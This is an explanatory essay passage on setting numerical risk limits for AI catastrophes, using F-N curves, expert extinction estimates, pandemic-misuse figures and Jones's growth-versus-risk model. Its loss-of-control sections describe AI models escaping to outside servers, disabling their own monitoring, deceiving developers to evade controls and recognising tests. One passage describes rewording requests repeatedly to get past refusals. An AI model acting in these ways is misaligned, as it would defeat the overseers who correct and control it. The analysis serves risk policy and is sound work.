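An AI limit also needs to specify a period and whether it applies to a model, a company or the whole industry. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit a company's planning cycle, but it would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to build. The limit also needs to specify whether it applies to each scenario separately or to all of them together. US regulators of rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Applying the combined limit to each hazard separately would have roughly tripled the permitted risk.

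They argue that the main benefit of a numerical limit is that it applies directly to the harm to society, rather than to a stand-in such as what a model can do. It also commits a company in advance, whereas otherwise the company could estimate the risk first and then decide that the result is acceptable. But a company with a fixed limit has a reason to produce a low estimate, so they suggest giving each step of a scenario to a different assessor to keep anyone from steering the total. They concede that risk estimates for AI are too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision, which they consider the main drawback. They would use a risk limit mainly to help choose capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop.

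Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) place AI risks in bands of severity and likelihood instead of estimating single numbers. As Jackson and colleagues describe the method, assessors work through a systematic list of an AI system's abilities, knowledge and means of acting, and trace paths from each to some harm before assigning the bands. A pair of bands forms a box on an F-N graph. Koessler and colleagues give example ranges of 1% to 5% likelihood and 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, for which expected deaths run from 100 to 5,000. Bands can reflect the uncertainty in an estimate but still leave a regulator with a fiftyfold range. They are most useful for sorting risks that differ by factors of thousands.

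The two papers from 2026 explain why nobody can yet draw a reliable F-N curve for AI. Engineers calculate the risk of a reactor by listing the ways it can fail, and Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can make such a list for a system that people use for almost anything. Researchers have begun with narrower cases. Murray and colleagues, for example, break a cyberattack into steps, ask experts how much AI raises the chance of success at each, and combine the answers. The results can include the probability that damage exceeds a given amount within a given time, which is what a point on an F-N curve shows.

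Most of these calculations assume that the steps are independent, and multiplying the failure rates of safety barriers relies on the same weak assumption. If five steps each succeed one time in ten, and the same skill determines whether all five succeed, the attack succeeds once in ten attempts instead of the once in 100,000 that independence implies. A calculation with ten estimated quantities has 45 pairs that might be related, and there is little data on any of them.

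Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested in interviews that the probability of human extinction from AI should be no more than about 1 in 100 million a year. He reasons that regulators already expect nuclear plants to keep meltdowns very rare, and that extinction should be rarer still. With 8 billion people alive, his limit allows about 80 expected deaths a year.

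Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to calculate and publish the chance that they will lose control of a system far more capable than people. He calls this chance the "Compton constant", after the odds that Arthur Compton reportedly set for the first atomic bomb. In 2025 Tegmark estimated it at around 90% for one way of supervising such a system. Publishing the calculation is his main demand, and companies could meet it before anyone agrees on a limit.

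### The extended line against expert estimates

AI researchers have given probabilities far above any of these limits. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% within 30 years. Estimates were lower in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, where the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events.

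A 10% chance over 20 years is about 0.5% a year if the risk is constant:

1 − 0.9^(1/20) ≈ 0.0053

The table compares these figures with the extended British line for an event that kills everyone, 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year, and with HSE's ordinary limit on the risk to a member of the public, 10⁻⁴ a year.

| Estimate or proposal | Yearly probability | Multiple of the extended line | Multiple of HSE's individual limit |
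|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over 20 years | 5.3 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 billion | 53 |
| Researchers' median, 5% over 100 years | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 410 million | 5 |
| Tournament experts, 3% by 2100 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 310 million | 4 |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 39 million | 0.5 |
| Russell's proposed limit | 10⁻⁸ | 8,000 | 0.0001 |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about 100, but even the lowest is at least 39 million times the limit set by the extended line. To pass, a developer would have to show that the chance of extinction over 20 years was below 1 in 40 billion, and the chance of a mistake in the argument would always be far greater than that. The extended line would therefore effectively ban any system that might conceivably cause extinction.

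Limits on individual risk don't need to be extended to cover AI catastrophes, and some estimates exceed HSE's limits while others don't. A 10% risk over 20 years would expose every person on Earth to five times the annual risk that HSE allows for workers in dangerous jobs. The superforecasters' estimate is half of HSE's limit for the public, but five times Hong Kong's. Anyone who accepts the higher estimates can call the risk intolerable by existing standards, without deciding how society should count simultaneous deaths.

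All these probabilities are opinions, and some respondents may have been guessing. The researchers' survey also covered a permanent loss of power that people might survive, so the risk of death is lower than the survey's figure. But a regulator can't treat an uncertain 5% as zero. Even if the researchers' median were ten times too high, the risk would still be 41 million times the limit set by the extended line.

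### What engineers have that AI assessors lack

Dam engineers learn from decades of failures, while AI assessors have incident databases, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as collections of voluntary reports that likely overrepresent events that attract public attention. None contains an accident on the scale of a pandemic, but this is weak evidence of safety because the record is short. GPT-4, the first of the current generation of large models to reach a mass audience, came out in March 2023. By the rule of three, three and a half years without a million-death AI accident show only that the yearly rate is probably below 86%.

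That record also describes systems that are already out of date. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies release new frontier models every few months. A dam that has stood for 50 years has shown evidence of its safety because it is still the same dam. A model released this month has no such history, and its predecessor's good behaviour is weaker evidence the more their abilities differ.

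Failure rates measured under normal use are also a poor guide to what happens under attack. Attackers look for the weakest safeguard, unlike accidental causes such as corrosion. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times out of 100. A careless user who asks once has a 1% chance of getting the answer. Someone who rewords the request 100 times, with an independent 1% chance each time, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then tell others which wording worked.

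Copies of one AI model also share its faults, which can change a hazard's position on the F-N curve. In an example with 1,000 chemical plants, each plant is run by a controller that fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴ a year and kills 10 people when it does. If the controllers fail separately, an accident kills 10 people about once in 10 years. If they all run the same model and one flaw disables them together, an accident kills 10,000 people about once in 10,000 years. Expected deaths are one a year in both cases. Both cases are at 100 times the British limit, because that line has a slope of −1. Against the steeper Dutch line, the separate failures are at 10,000 times the limit and the joint failure is at 10 million times. A regulator therefore has to know whether the copies would fail separately or together before placing the hazard on the graph. A million hours of operation by identical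 copies under similar conditions reveals little about a flaw that only unusual conditions expose.

Some AI risks also come from a company's one-time decision. If a developer trains a system that could take control of the world's institutions, most of the risk may arise in the first months. A limit on total probability would then fit better than a limit on yearly frequency, as it would for a single laboratory experiment.

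### Pandemics that AI helps to cause

These difficulties are less severe for misuse than for loss of control. A person who uses AI to make a pathogen adds to an existing hazard, and assessors can ask how large the increase is.

In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in biology or biosecurity put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and suppliers screened orders for synthetic DNA.

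The extended British line allows such an event with a frequency of 10⁻⁷ a year. The experts' estimates were 30,000 times that limit without the AI, 150,000 times with it and 40,000 times with the AI and safeguards. All three exceed the limit, so the line can't help to choose between them. Expected deaths can help, because the more capable AI adds at least 1,200 a year and the safeguards remove at least 1,100 of those. This is a strong case for the safeguards even if the experts were wrong by a factor of ten.

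The relative increase in risk depends on the baseline. The AI multiplies the risk from other human-caused epidemics by five, but it adds at most 30% to the risk from all large epidemics, because natural epidemics that kill a million people occur about once in 25 years. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating any increase in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Here the absolute increase is 1.2 percentage points a year with either baseline.

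An AI company controls only some of the factors that determine pandemic risk. It can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious users, but it can't control how many people want to cause a pandemic or how fast governments distribute vaccines. A limit on total pandemic risk would hold the company responsible for those factors too. A limit on the risk its own model adds is fairer, provided that someone also monitors the total.

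### Loss of control

A catastrophe in which AI systems escape human control has no baseline risk, because it could not have happened before such systems existed, so its added risk equals its total risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring added risk only for hazards that AI makes worse, which they contrast with scenarios in which an AI system itself goes rogue.

The number of deaths is also unclear. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophes that affect about 10% of the world's population, from which people could recover, from existential ones, which permanently destroy humanity's potential. The existential category includes extinction, but also a world in which AI systems or a dictatorship hold power permanently and most people survive. An F-N curve would place a permanent loss of self-government that killed no one at zero deaths, below any fatal accident,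 so ranking it as worse than such an accident requires a different scale.

Experts disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is possible at all, and this disagreement affects risk estimates more than engineering details do. Amadori and colleagues divide opinion into three camps. Some people expect advanced AI to escape control and end human rule or human life, others expect whoever builds it first to dominate everyone else, and others expect it to replace a great deal of human work without overturning the world order. Suppose an official thinks the first camp has only a 2% chance of being right, and that extinction would have a 25% chance of following if it is. The chance of extinction from loss of control is then 0.5%. A safety test that assumes one of the other views is right would barely change that estimate.

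The developers' frameworks reflect this uncertainty. When Stelling and colleagues examined them, xAI had set a tolerance for misuse, expressed as a death toll, but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) "exploratory" and attached no acceptance criteria to them. Companies have also planned least for loss of control, with a median score of 6% for processes to show that a model is under control.

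### Limiting events that come before the catastrophe

Nuclear regulators face a similar shortage of evidence, since very few reactor accidents have killed members of the public. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore uses benchmarks of one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years and one large early release of radioactivity in 100,000. Core damage usually comes before a release, and it happens often enough to count. Five power reactors at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima suffered severe core damage in about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or once in 4,000, which is 2.5 times the core-damage benchmark. This count mixes reactor designs, but it can show that a calculation was too optimistic. No operating record could do that for a limit of 10⁻¹².

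The equivalent events for AI might be the theft of a model, a model that copies itself to a computer outside its developer's control, or a model that disables its own monitoring. As with laboratory infections, regulators could calculate a tolerable frequency of escapes from a tolerable frequency of catastrophe if they knew q, the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe. Under Russell's limit of 10⁻⁸ a year, they could allow one escape in 100,000 years if one escape in 1,000 would lead to extinction, or one in 100 years if one in a million would.

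Nobody knows q, and it rises as models become more capable, so a rate of escapes that is tolerable this year may be too high next year. Koessler and colleagues accept that although the frequency of a dangerous event is usually easier to estimate than the frequency of the final harm, deciding how often to tolerate it is harder. The method also depends on detecting the dangerous event. Reactor operators would soon discover a melted core, but a model that deceives its developer might go undetected until the catastrophe itself.

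SB 53 will produce some data, because developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The office must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. But the law counts a model's theft or escape from control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model that copied itself to an outside server and harmed nobody would be the closest AI equivalent of core damage in a nuclear reactor, but the escape alone would not count. The incident would count if the model had also used deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A regulator that wanted a precursor limit would need reports of harmless escapes and the number of hours that models had run.

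### Thresholds for what a model can do

In practice, companies use capability thresholds. A developer tests whether a model can, for example, help a novice make a weapon, and must add safeguards if it can. OpenAI's framework contained one of the few numerical thresholds that Stelling and colleagues found. It concerned AI that speeds up AI research, and it applied if, for several months, a generation's worth of improvement took one fifth as long as in 2024.

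Koessler and colleagues defend setting thresholds for a model's abilities because a developer can test those abilities much more reliably than it can estimate the probability of a disaster. They would use risk limits to choose those thresholds. Regulators would decide how much risk is tolerable, work out which ability would push the risk above that level, and have companies test for it.

Companies haven't shown that their thresholds work this way. None of the 12 frameworks includes an advance justification for why its safeguards at a given threshold would keep the remaining risk tolerable. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds cover whether a harm is possible but not the circumstances that make it likely. A model is much more dangerous if anyone can download it than if its developer runs it on monitored servers, but its test score is the same either way. Jackson and colleagues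 add that models can recognise when they are being tested, and that many tests have become too easy to distinguish between the newest systems.

Because of these faults, capability thresholds measure risk poorly, but engineers can check them before a release, so they may still be more useful than a probability that engineers can't estimate. The larger problem is that a company can move the threshold. With a risk limit, people could at least see how much extra danger the change allowed.

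### Comparing a model with what already exists

Some frameworks assess how much risk a model adds compared with the alternatives. If dangerous instructions are already widely available in libraries, a model that repeats them adds little risk. French transport regulators apply a similar principle, requiring a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones.

The difficulty is that the baseline changes. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model or a competitor's. If each new model may add 20% to the risk that the previous ones created, the risk can be 6.2 times as high after ten releases, even though no single release looks alarming. In late 2025, the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI both contained clauses that relied on a changing baseline. Anthropic's allowed it to lower its required safeguards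 if a competitor had released an equally dangerous model without them, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If every company reasons like this, they can all lower their safeguards to match the least careful one.

California's SB 53 closes part of this gap. The law disregards information that a model gives if it is available in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (foundation models are, broadly, general-purpose models). A company can therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. This keeps the baseline roughly where it was before such models existed, although the baseline will become harder to establish as AI contributes to more of what people publish.

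### Bans

A ban resembles a vertical cut-off, but it applies to a kind of system instead of a death toll. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of AI "red lines" to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. The EU's AI Act already prohibits some uses of AI, and campaigners want governments to agree on more prohibitions. In October 2025, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable.

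The statement does not require proof to one part in 800 billion, as the extended line does, because scientific consensus is a matter of judgement. But people can dispute what counts as consensus and as superintelligence. Inspectors can search for a nerve agent, but a company can train a general-purpose model for medicine and later discover that it can also design weapons. Anyone who expects great benefits from such a system will also see the delay as a harm. Touzet and colleagues, whose work Jackson and colleagues summarise, would combine the approaches by requiring developers to guarantee that a few unacceptable events cannot happen and to estimate probabilities for the rest. Nobody yet knows how to give such a guarantee for software as complex as a large AI model.

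### Trading growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but causes extinction with a probability δ each year. Society decides how many years to use it for. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by g and costs δ × v, so society should continue as long as

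g > δ × v

Jones starts with v = 6, based on what people pay to reduce small risks to their own lives. With growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk, the gain is 10% and the loss is 6% (v times the risk), so society should begin using AI. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them, and v rises until the loss equals the gain. The result depends on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value and is also used in Weitzman's theorem.

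| η | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times as high | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times as high | 2% |

In the model, the tolerable risk depends on AI's benefits, which no limit line includes. With v = 6 and 10% growth, starting is worthwhile if the yearly chance of extinction is below 1.7%, which is 13 billion times the extended British line. The estimate of 0.5% a year is well below that cut-off. If AI added only 2% a year to consumption, the cut-off would fall to 0.33%, and the same estimate would exceed it. The conclusion that starting is worthwhile therefore depends on a growth rate that the world economy has never sustained.

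Longer lives would strengthen the case for taking risks with AI. Jones notes that a second car adds little, while an extra year of life keeps its value. If AI could extend a person's remaining life from 40 years to 80, someone who cared only about expected years of life, and valued future years as much as present ones, would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death to get the extension.

The calculation fits one person choosing for themselves better than a government choosing for everyone. A few companies and their customers may collect much of the growth, while people who never agreed to the gamble share the risk equally. A value of life estimated from small personal risks also leaves out future generations and anything else that would be lost if humanity went extinct. The simple model also treats δ as fixed, but developers can lower it by spending more on safety or by waiting. Even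 a society that finds the gamble worthwhile at 1% a year should therefore first find out how much extra spending or delay it would take to get the same growth at 0.1%.

Jones examined how much to spend on reducing the risk of AI catastrophe in a 2025 paper. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its yearly output during the Covid-19 pandemic to avoid a roughly 0.3% risk of death. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. That is an upper limit on what to pay, and it assumes the spending would remove the risk. If nobody knows which precautions work, much of the money could be wasted.
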